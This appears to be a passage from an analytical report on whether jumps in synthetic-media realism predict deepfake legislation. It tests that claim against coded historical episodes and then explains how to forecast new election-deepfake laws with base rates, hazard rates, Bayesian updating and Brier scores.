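| Google's Duplex, 2018 | Human-sounding phone assistant | Google promises disclosure | – | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Slowed Pelosi video, 2019 | Little | California election law | 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fake Drake song, 2023 | Cheap cloned singing | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
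| Fake nudes of schoolgirls, autumn 2023 | Better fakes from one photograph | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fake Biden calls, 2024 | Cheap cloned speech | FCC ruling, state election laws | 4 or less | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI video of actors, from September 2025 | Lifelike scenes from a short prompt | Company promises so far | Open | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
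| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | Undressing someone in a public reply | EU ban | 6 | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The counts

The dispute over AI video of actors can't be counted yet because its 24-month window runs until September 2027. Of the other 17 episodes, eight followed a jump in realism, and four of those led to a statute within 24 months. The remaining nine had no recent jump, and seven of them led to a statute.

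| Feature | Statute when present | Statute when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Realism jump | 4 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Victim | 8 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Sex or children | 5 of 6 | 6 of 11 |
| Legal tool | 7 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Sponsor | 9 of 12 | 2 of 5 |
| Blocker | 3 of 4 | 8 of 13 |

Statutes were less common after a jump in realism than without one, but this doesn't show that realism protects a practice from regulation. Historians usually record an episode with no technical novelty because somebody proposed or passed a law, so the nine episodes without a jump were likely to include many statutes.

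The presence of a legal tool best separates the episodes that led to a statute from those that did not. But if the 11 statutes had been assigned to the 17 episodes at random, a result at least as favourable to legal tools would have come up about 9 percent of the time. With six features to compare, one could easily look this good by luck.

The eight jumps also divide by whether they had identifiable victims. Four of the five with victims led to statutes, while none of the three without victims did. The exception is sound film, which put cinema musicians out of work but didn't copy or humiliate them. The link between victims and statutes is a reasonable hypothesis to test on new cases, but these eight can't confirm it because the hypothesis came from them.

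### Reversing the doubtful codings

Four codings of realism could reasonably go the other way. Three of these cases would then count as jumps, since photo-editing software was fairly new in 1996, game graphics were improving in 2005, and Grok's edits may have been better than those of earlier tools. With all three recoded, jumps led to a statute about as often (seven of 11, or 64 percent) as episodes without a jump did (four of six, or 67 percent). This count is generous to the threshold claim, because the 1996 and 2005 laws have no dated trigger from which to measure 24 months.

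Other changes to how the cases are classified weaken the claim. Apps could make a fake nude from one photograph by 2019, so the school cases of 2023 may reflect wider use more than better pictures. It is also doubtful that the state election laws of 2024 were a response to the Biden calls, since states had been passing such laws since 2019. With both changes, two of seven jumps in realism led to a statute, compared with eight of ten episodes without a jump. If we also judge the Drake song by what Congress did instead of what Tennessee did, only one of the seven jumps led to a statute.

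Californian legislators expected much better fakes than the Pelosi video. If that expectation counts as a jump in realism, and the three generous codings above are accepted, realism has a small advantage, with eight of 12 against three of five. But a claim that relies on expected realism is almost impossible to refute.

### Why any pattern in the table is probably too strong

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a historical pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The examples include the printing press, comic books, radio and video games. Dickinson uses them to argue that general law on fraud and other harms usually suffices, which may be right. But these examples can't show how often a new technology causes a scare, because the cases people remember are mostly those that caused a stir.

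Failed bills are even easier to overlook than technologies that caused no alarm. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo analysed 319 state deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024, most of which do not appear in any history of the subject. Public Citizen records an Alaska bill that passed the state senate in May 2025 and the house in 2026, but only after legislators had removed the part on election deepfakes. A table that included such bills would show far more sponsors who failed to get the regulation they proposed.

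The cases also omit countries such as South Korea. Williams describes a 2020 law there that punishes making sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them. The government proposed it after the Nth Room case, in which Telegram users subjected women and minors to rape and other abuse, and also made deepfakes. The scandal had victims and sexual content, but much of the horror was about real violence, so it would be hard to say what the realism of the fakes contributed.

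Hindsight affects how episodes are coded. Once a law exists, its sponsors give interviews and historians look for a cause, while nobody searches as hard for the supporters of a failed bill. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, for example, presents Michael McNamara as the leader of the effort. The blocker column has a similar flaw. Episodes with a blocker seem more likely to produce a statute only because a court can't strike down a law that doesn't exist. A better test would have researchers code each episode from reports published before its outcome, without knowing how it ended.

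The cases also influence one another. Public Citizen has offered legislators a *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications*, which covers media made to look "realistic but false". MultiState notes that most such laws cover only fakes realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. If states copied that wording from a template or from each other, counting the dozens of laws with a realism test would overstate how many states independently judged that realism was the problem.

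The table has one row for each episode instead of one for each law. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps one federal law and 63 state laws on AI-generated intimate images. Counting each of the 63 as a success for the threshold claim would make a few jumps in realism look like many. Laws on digital replicas also cluster. The law firm Haynes Boone lists California, Illinois, Montana, New York and Tennessee as having acted in 2024 and 2025.

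Even without hindsight, it is hard to measure cause and effect when many events happen close together. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares a measure of deepfake risk, adjusted for media coverage, in the three months before and after 22 laws, platform policies and other events. Average risk rose from 0.97 standard deviations below its baseline before the early laws and platform bans to 0.03 above it afterwards. Measured risk was therefore not at a peak when these rules were introduced, which counts against the idea that a surge of harmful fakes forced legislators to act. But some of the three-month windows probably overlap, and the later rise could have had other causes.

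Several recent episodes are unfinished. Denmark proposed a law in 2025 to give people control over realistic imitations of their appearance and voice, and *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) still describes it as a proposal. The Grok affair is also only partly over. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner concluded on 11 June 2026 that X and xAI had failed to get valid consent for using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes. The companies agreed to yearly outside audits, but the commissioner had not yet judged whether the audits would work.

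A statute may also have less effect than its place in the outcome column suggests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines three websites after the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, both in 2025. It uses other content on the three sites to estimate how many sexual deepfakes people would have shared there without these events. Sharing did not fall below that estimate, and users of the closed site seem to have moved to the others.

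### Realistic media that people accepted

One way to correct for remembered scares is to look for media that became much more realistic without provoking much restriction.

Film effects are the clearest example. Backstage recounts that after Paul Walker died, the studio completed scenes for *Furious 7* (2015) with visual effects and stand-ins, including two of his brothers. For *Rogue One* (2016), Lucasfilm recreated Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994. The Conversation reported that some viewers disliked the digital Cushing because he looked artificial, some had ethical objections and others assumed he was a live actor. Lucasfilm had sought and received permission from Cushing's estate, even though British law recognised no right to control a dead person's likeness.

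The New Atlantis considered digital resurrection more dubious than making living actors look younger, which was already widespread, and both practices continue. The director Andy Serkis confirmed in July 2026 that a new *Lord of the Rings* film would use AI for "a little bit of de-aging", according to ComicBookMovie.com's *The Lord Of The Rings* (2026). An AI replica of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, appears in *As Deep As the Grave*, the subject of AV Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"*. The state laws on replicas that Haynes Boone lists came about eight years after *Rogue One* and generally deal with rights and contracts instead of banning the technique.

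Assistant voices became more lifelike with little backlash before and after Duplex. Google gave its Assistant more natural voices from a neural network called WaveNet in October 2017. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress. It kept ChatGPT's other voices, which were similarly lifelike, so the objection was to the resemblance and not to lifelike speech in general.

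Synthetic narration has spread in much the same way. Apple began selling audiobooks with AI narrators in January 2023, and Amazon's Audible offered publishers AI narration in May 2025. Narrators objected, but neither company stopped. In January 2025 the editor of *The Brutalist* revealed that software from Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, had improved the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Critics complained, yet Adrien Brody won an Academy Award for the film that March. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) reports Respeecher's view that disclosure isn't always the right answer, because labelling a character's voice as synthetic may spoil the audience's experience.

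The BBC relied on disclosure when it swapped people's faces to protect their anonymity in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. A narrator explained the technique and captions marked each altered face. Leibowicz and Cardona contrast this with Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, which decided against a similar plan partly because audiences weren't yet familiar with synthetic media.

Phone cameras have altered far more pictures than any film studio. In March 2023 a Reddit user used a Samsung phone to photograph a deliberately blurred picture of the Moon, and the phone added detail that the picture didn't contain. Google's Pixel 8, released that October, could replace a person's expression in a group photograph with a better one from another shot. Both features drew criticism, but neither led to a ban. People were mostly changing their own pictures for harmless purposes.

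The table already includes assistant voices, through Duplex. Adding film effects, synthetic narration and phone cameras brings the total to 11 jumps in realism, and the share that led to a statute within 24 months falls from 50 percent to 36 percent (four of 11). But these three cases were chosen because little restriction followed, so they bias the count in the opposite direction. Nobody has a complete list of the times a medium became more realistic, so the true rate can't be calculated.

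### When poor realism is the objection

Some people condemn AI images because they look bad. "Slop", a word for mass-produced, low-quality AI content, was Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025. That December, Amazon removed AI-generated English dubs of several anime from Prime Video after viewers complained that they sounded lifeless.

David Fincher's film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* provoked similar complaints in November 2026. *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the filmmaker and critic Patrick Tomasso, who listed faces that changed within a scene, "goofy physics" and garbled fine lines. Critics had long praised Fincher for digital effects that nobody noticed, which suggests that they did not object to all artificial images.

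If people condemn fakes for their poor quality, the condemnation should fade as realism improves, which is the reverse of the threshold claim. Older digital effects show the same tendency. AV Club's *Why de-aging is always a crapshoot* criticises recent attempts to make actors look young for their uneven results.

However, some people who point to flaws may really object to lost jobs or dishonesty, and cite flaws because they are the easiest evidence that a studio used AI. Viewers searched Fincher's trailer for signs of AI long before the film opened. In *Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint to Replace Actors?*, Strange (2026) refused to join in because films are full of odd mistakes, many of which people wrongly blame on AI, and asked for honest disclosure instead. In *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics*, Tan (2026)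 writes that viewers and critics also attacked the film *Young Washington* in June over its reported use of AI. An experiment could separate these motives by showing people flawless scenes and telling half the (participants) that AI made them. If that half still objected, better quality would not end the complaints.

So far, slop has led mainly to changes by companies. Pinterest, for instance, added a setting in October 2025 that lets users see fewer AI images. A bad picture usually has no identifiable victim, and it would be hard to write a law against poor quality.

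### What survives of the threshold claim

The strong form of the claim that realism predicts regulation fails, because people accepted de-aged actors, synthetic narrators and altered phone pictures for years. Allowing more than 24 months for regulation to appear would make the claim fit a few more cases, but it would also make the test weaker, since most media eventually attract some law.

The table tests the weak form, that realism is necessary, less directly. Several of the seven statutes without a recent jump concerned media that had become realistic long before. Roberson's portrait was a real photograph, and studios had been retouching sitters convincingly for a century when Israel passed its law. These laws show that realism doesn't determine when regulation arrives, but regulation may still require it.

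Legislators passed California's election and games laws, Virginia's law on face swaps and the 1996 ban on computer-made images of children while the material was still crude. These cases are the better evidence against the weak form, because they show that legislators may regulate material even when people can still tell it from the real thing.

Fakes that humiliate someone need only be realistic enough for viewers to recognise the person. Williams notes that people who post sexual deepfakes usually label them as fake, so the victim's recognisable face matters more than whether anyone is fooled. When the European ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, called such images a form of gender-based violence (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026). That reason for a ban would apply to any fake in which viewers could recognise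 the victim.

Fraud and the replacement of performers require more realism than that, so a jump in realism can make laws regulating them more likely. But for many uses, the outputs were realistic enough well before they became indistinguishable from recordings.

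## Signals, and how to turn them into a probability

Realism alone doesn't show which use of synthetic media legislators will restrict next, so a forecaster needs other signals. A good signal differs between the places or uses that later get a law and those that don't, and it appears early enough to use in a forecast. Surveys most often report general public concern, which is a poor signal because nearly everyone is already concerned.

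### Public concern is near its ceiling

*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2024 survey of 1,403 UK adults, in which 90.4 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Between 87 and 94 percent were concerned about each of the particular consequences they were asked about, including election interference, fraud and child abuse material. In a US survey reported in Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84 percent of respondents wanted labels on AI-generated posts and 81 percent wanted a rule requiring platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes. Republicans and Democrats gave broadly similar answers.

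Concern in the UK survey is already at 90 percent, so it has little room to rise, and the sampling error of about 1.5 points would hide a small change. The level of concern is also a poor guide to where legislators will act, because people are almost equally concerned about uses that legislators have restricted and uses they haven't. In the Boston University survey, 84 percent wanted protection against unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses, but 13 months later a single senator blocked the NO FAKES Act, which would provide it.

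People can also agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. Sippy and colleagues let people choose as many remedies as they liked from a list, and 72.1 percent chose strict legislation. Similarly, the musicians' union collected millions of coupons against sound films, but people kept buying tickets. A survey would be more informative if respondents had to rank a deepfake law against other things they want from their legislators.

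Personal fear varies more than general concern, but it would have misled forecasters. In the UK survey, 60.7 percent feared being targeted by deepfake fraud and 26.1 percent by deepfake pornography. But legislators have passed far more new laws on sexual deepfakes than on deepfake fraud, probably because fraud was already a crime.

### Signals from the technology and its victims

Detection scores such as d' are most relevant to fraud and the replacement of performers, which depend on convincing outputs. But a convincing demonstration doesn't show that anyone will use the technology to do harm. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) cites an online quiz about a synthetic video of Richard Nixon. In the quiz, 49 percent of visitors said they had believed the altered face was real, and 65 percent said they had believed the voice. Malicious political deepfakes still played only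 a minor part in the 2020 election.

A forecaster can measure ease of use by recording how much money, time, skill and source material a fake requires. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2023 industry estimate that anyone with one clear photograph of a face could make a one-minute pornographic deepfake for free in under 25 minutes. Such estimates don't show how many people will find the tool or want to use it. Surveys can measure use, but the 8.1 percent in the UK survey who had made a deepfake included people who made harmless face swaps for fun. It may be more useful to watch for a popular app that adds the ability to make fakes and publishes the results automatically, because this combination made the Grok images so visible.

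Reports of victims come from police records, helplines, incident databases and surveys. Police records and helplines miss people who stay silent, and several of the Bangladeshi women whom Sultana and colleagues interviewed expected to stay silent. Surveys can reach some of these people, but memory is unreliable. Sippy and colleagues tested this by asking people whether they had seen six political deepfakes that had circulated and five that the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1 percent recalled a real one and 3.5 percent recalled an invented one. If people are equally likely to misremember both kinds, more than a third of the reported sightings of real deepfakes were false.

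Companies' counts need similar care. Sippy and colleagues mention a report in which Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, found ten times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022. Attacks may well have increased, but a company also finds more fakes when it gains customers or improves its detector. A forecaster should look for a series that uses the same method and covers the same population each year.

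Counting articles is an easy way to measure press attention, but journalists often write about harms that haven't happened yet. Henry Ajder, who co-wrote a 2019 report on deepfakes, complained in MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* that sensational speculation about politics had overshadowed real cases. According to Sippy and colleagues, the report found that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. New laws also generate articles, so a rise in coverage can be a result of legislation as well as a cause. Counting only articles that name a victim or a documented incident would remove much of the speculation.

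### Signals from legislatures and agencies

Drafted bills are closer to the outcome, but almost every state has some. Forecasters can use Public Citizen's tracker to check how well a bill's existence predicts a law. At the start of 2025, 29 states had never passed an election-deepfake law. About 26 of them considered a bill that year, and seven passed one.

A bill's progress is more informative. In 12 of the 29 states, at least one chamber passed a bill in 2025, and seven of those 12 (58 percent) had a law by the end of the year. Even a bill that both chambers vote for may not become law, because they must agree on one text and the governor may veto it. Both chambers passed bills in Georgia, Maryland, Vermont and Virginia in 2025, but none of those states enacted a law that year.

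A bill's progress is also a better predictor of whether a state will enact a law than of when. In spring 2025 Pluribus News reported that election-deepfake bills were advancing in Maryland, Montana and Vermont. Montana's governor signed one that May, but the other two states didn't have a law until spring 2026.

Bipartisan sponsorship is another sign that a bill may pass. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) covers state deepfake bills of every kind. By 10 July 2025, legislatures had enacted 30 of the 106 bills with sponsors from both parties (28 percent), 14 of the 88 with only Republican sponsors (16 percent) and 15 of the 141 with only Democratic sponsors (11 percent). Bipartisan support may help a bill pass, but legislators may also be more willing to sponsor a bill that already looks likely to pass.

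An agency may ask for comments and then do nothing further, so an inquiry can be a misleading signal. *Is That Real?* (McKenzie, 2023) reports that in August 2023 the Federal Election Commission invited comments on extending its ban on fraudulent campaign advertising to deepfakes. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring television and radio stations to disclose AI in political advertisements. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that the FCC's rule was unlikely to take effect before early voting began, and that both agencies had probably put off action until after the election. Yet the FCC had acted within weeks on AI robocalls, where it could use an existing law. An agency's legal powers and procedure are therefore a better guide to whether it will act than the opening of an inquiry.

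Laws elsewhere show that a proposal can pass, and they give legislators wording to copy. But a copied law may have the same constitutional weakness as the original. And as more states act, those without a law are increasingly the reluctant ones, so a long list of existing laws can make the next one seem more likely than it is.

### Choosing a base rate

A forecast should begin with an outcome with a deadline and a base rate, before considering what is special about the case. According to the Ballotpedia report, legislatures had enacted 64 of roughly 335 state deepfake bills by 10 July 2025, which gives a base rate of about 19 percent for an ordinary bill. That is fairly close to MultiState's 23 percent for the whole year.

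CAID's 8 percent figure is probably much too low. Its table shows about 23 enacted deepfake bills since 2019, whereas Ballotpedia counted 174 by July 2025. CAID also found no deepfake bills in Indiana, Maine or Michigan, but Public Citizen's tracker lists an election-deepfake law in each. If nothing else is known about a bill, about 20 percent is a better starting point.

Bill counts depend heavily on the definition used. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) found only 64 bills in its biometrics and deepfakes category for 2025, less than a fifth of Ballotpedia's total. A forecaster should take bill and law counts from the same source, because dividing Ballotpedia's 64 laws by the University of Florida's 64 bills would suggest that every bill passes.

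The base rate also has to match the question. Ryan (2026), in *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year*, counted 47 states with at least one deepfake law in early April 2026. By late July, legislatures had enacted 58 deepfake bills that year, but the number of states with a law had risen only to 49 because most of the new laws were in states that already had one. A forecast of whether another state will act should therefore use a rate per state, not per bill. Counting bills can also treat related attempts as independent chances. For example, the seven election-deepfake bills or pairs of bills that failed in New York in June 2026 were several attempts at similar rules.

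### The hazard rate for election-deepfake laws

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. It suits this problem because each state can pass its first law only once, so the number of states without one falls over time.

Underhill and Kuckuk, in *Deepfakes in Elections*, counted 23 states with election-deepfake laws in April 2025 for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Kansas Press Association gives the Conference's count for June 2026 as 31. On these figures, 8 of the 27 remaining states acted in 14 months and 19 did not. If the monthly hazard, h, was the same throughout, then:

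(1 − h)^14 = 19/27

This gives an h of about 0.025, or 2.5 percent a month. The chance that a state still has no law after another 12 months is 0.975^12, or about 74 percent, so the chance that it passes one is about 26 percent. Across 19 states, the expected number of new laws is about five.

But the two counts aren't quite comparable. According to the dates in Public Citizen's tracker, nine states passed their first law between the two counts, so the total should have reached 32. The April list includes Hawaii, but the June count probably leaves it out because, as Ryan notes, its law is no longer in effect. Neither count includes Massachusetts, whose law had expired before April 2025.

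With nine new laws instead of eight, the hazard rises to 2.9 percent a month and the yearly chance to 29 percent. That leaves 18 states, including Massachusetts, and the estimate is still about five new laws. The mismatch barely changes this estimate, but it could decide a question about whether the count would reach 32.

Legislative calendars are a bigger problem. Of the 33 states that have ever passed an election-deepfake law, 29 passed their first between March and July. Most legislatures meet in the first half of the year, so the true monthly chance that a state passes its first law is high in spring and close to zero in autumn. At 2.5 percent a month, about two of the 19 states would be expected to act between June and late October 2026, but none did.

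The period used for the estimate also covered more than one lawmaking season, running from the second half of the 2025 season to near the end of the 2026 season, whereas the following 12 months include only one spring. Counting by calendar year avoids this problem. The table shows how many states passed their first election-deepfake law each year, based on the dates in Public Citizen's tracker.

| Year | States with no previous law | First laws | Share |
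|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| 2024 | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| 2025 | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| 2026, to 21 October | 22 | 5 | 23% |

At 23 percent, about four of the 17 states that have never passed a law would pass one in 2027, though anything from two to six would be unsurprising. The true range is wider because states copy one another, and a court ruling against one law could discourage several legislatures at once.

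The rate could fall if the most willing states have already acted, but it has been nearly the same for two years, so the table doesn't yet give a strong reason to go below 23 percent. The remaining states also don't have unusually long gaps between sessions, because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, whose legislatures normally meet only in odd-numbered years, already have laws.

### Adjusting the estimate for one state

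Suppose the question is whether Virginia will enact its first election-deepfake law by 31 December 2027, according to Public Citizen's tracker. The base rate is 23 percent. Bayes' rule gives a way to adjust it for a signal:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 23 percent becomes 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears before a law divided by how often it appears when no law follows. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. General concern about deepfakes is high almost everywhere, so its ratio is probably close to 1.

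The tracker shows a stronger signal in Virginia, where both chambers passed a bill in 2026 before it failed in March. Five states passed their first law in 2026, and two of them, Maryland and Vermont, had passed a bill through both chambers in 2025. Two of the 17 states that did not pass a law, Georgia and Virginia, had also gotten a bill through both chambers that year. The signal appeared in 40 percent of the states that passed a law and 12 percent of those that didn't, a ratio of about 3.4.

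Five new laws are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Vermont's law was the same bill finishing its passage. The ratio of 3 used here is therefore only illustrative. It raises Virginia's odds from 0.30 to 0.90, which is a probability of 47 percent (0.90 / 1.90). A ratio of 2 would give 37 percent, and a ratio of 5 would give 60 percent.

Bipartisan sponsors, a supportive poll and the number of states with similar laws are overlapping signals. A bill with sponsors from both parties, for example, is more likely to pass both chambers, so multiplying by a separate ratio for each signal would count some of the same evidence twice. Virginia's governor vetoed two bills in 2025, and the state has since elected a new governor, which seems a reason to raise the forecast slightly. But the 2026 bill failed before the new governor could sign or veto it. Without better evidence of the new governor's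 views, 47 percent is a reasonable forecast.

The forecaster should write down the probability, the date and the reasons, then update the probability as the 2027 session proceeds. A favorable vote in one chamber should raise it. If the session ends without a bill, the probability should fall sharply, even though the deadline is months away.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 47 percent forecast for Virginia would score 0.28 if the law passed and 0.22 if it didn't.

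One score is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a good 47 percent forecast fails about half the time. A forecaster needs to average scores over many questions. A simple benchmark is 0.25, the score for always saying 50 percent. A harder benchmark is the score for using the base rate on every question.

At the start of 2026, 22 states had never passed an election-deepfake law, and five of them passed one that year. A forecaster who gave each state the previous year's rate of 24 percent would have had an average score of 0.176. In four of the 22 states, both chambers had passed a bill in 2025. Applying a likelihood ratio of 3 to those four would have raised their forecasts to 49 percent. Two of them passed a law, and the average score would have improved to 0.164.

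That improvement is overstated because the ratio was calculated from the same 2026 results. A fair test would fix the ratio now and apply it to the 2027 sessions. Even then, the result might depend on one or two states, so a forecaster would do better to include other kinds of deepfake law and other countries.

### How past forecasts turned out

Early forecasts about election deepfakes varied greatly in precision. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018) quotes WIRED's account of a bet by Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale. In June 2018 Crootof wagered a cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year, and that the video would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. Crootof appears to have lost. The deadline and the number of views made the bet easy to check, though "disrupt"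 still required some judgement.

In December 2018, Hwang noted in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections, and bet that they would make no significant appearance in 2020 either. Meneses found that few people shared this view. Senator Marco Rubio warned that a realistic fake video could throw the country into crisis, and Adam Schiff described a "nightmarish" scenario for the campaign. In one survey that Meneses cites, 42 percent of people thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would mislead voters in 2020. About a year before the election, the security company Nisos correctly forecast that disinformation campaigns would not use deepfakes widely.

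Meneses argues that the warnings helped prevent the harm by leading platforms to adopt rules, states to pass laws and voters to become more alert, while the technology remained difficult to use. Platform rules may have deterred some people, but only California and Texas had election-deepfake laws, so state law can't explain why deepfakes were rare elsewhere. Meneses also quotes a simpler explanation, that selective editing and outright lies already worked well enough. If that is right, a forecaster in 2019 should have asked whether deepfakes offered any advantage over those methods, as well as whether they looked real.

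Most of the warnings can't be scored because they said only that deepfakes "could" affect the election, not how likely that was. The same problem returned in 2024. *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) reported political consultants' fears that AI could sway a close race, and noted that some 44,000 votes in three states had decided the 2020 election. That margin shows that a small effect could matter, but not that a deepfake was likely to cause one. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) later found little evidence that AI had affected the campaign as much as people had feared.

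The predictions may also have been early. In an article collected by the AI Incident Database (2022), Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness said the world was "nowhere near" the disasters people had imagined in 2018. According to the same article, new image generators might yet bring those disasters closer. But someone who predicted disruption for 2020 would still have given bad advice about that year if it came in 2030.

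Legislators acted on these warnings even though the predicted disruption to the election didn't happen. A forecaster who expected few laws because they doubted the harm would have predicted too few.

In 2025, the annual State of AI Report predicted that within a year a film or short made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise and provoke a backlash. The report required both, so an angry reaction to a bad trailer would not count. It expected *Critterz*, an animated feature backed by OpenAI, to provide the test.

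A different film, the AI short *Thanksgiving Day*, came closest. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) recounts that it won a public vote at a competition called Frame Forward, and that the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it after a backlash. The report graded its prediction "partial" because one public vote doesn't establish broad acclaim. That seems fair, since the forecast required both broad acclaim and a backlash.

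Other grades were more generous. In 2023 the report predicted that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. It also graded this "partial", explaining "Not yet, but there's still time." The forecast had a one-year deadline, so it should have been graded a miss. The report publishes its reasons, so readers can at least correct the grade themselves.

By its own count, State of AI Report had 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a full-hit rate of 48 percent. Many of the predictions concerned unusual events, so this rate isn't necessarily worse than a coin toss. The report finds that its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. But it gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether the predictions that came true were made with more confidence.

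The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Before 2026, how many US states will pass legislation regulating deepfakes?* (2024) in March 2024. Its eight forecasters had a median of 34.9 states and gave a 50 percent chance that the number would fall between 26.3 and 39.8. If the question covered any deepfake law, the result was 47 states, and their forecast was much too low. If it covered only political deepfakes, the result was 28, which was inside their range. Even a miss would not prove that the forecasters were poor, because a 50 percent range should miss half the time.

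Prediction markets also produce probabilities, but their prices mean little without enough traders. Struct's *Will the DEFIANCE Act become law this year?* concerns a bill that would let victims of intimate deepfakes sue in federal court. The market's well-written terms set a deadline of 31 December 2026, list the ways a bill can become law and name Congress's website as the main source. But five traders had exchanged a total of $9, so a single small bet could have changed the price. The use of Congress's website is still worth copying, because CAID wrongly reports that the DEFIANCE Act became law in 2024.
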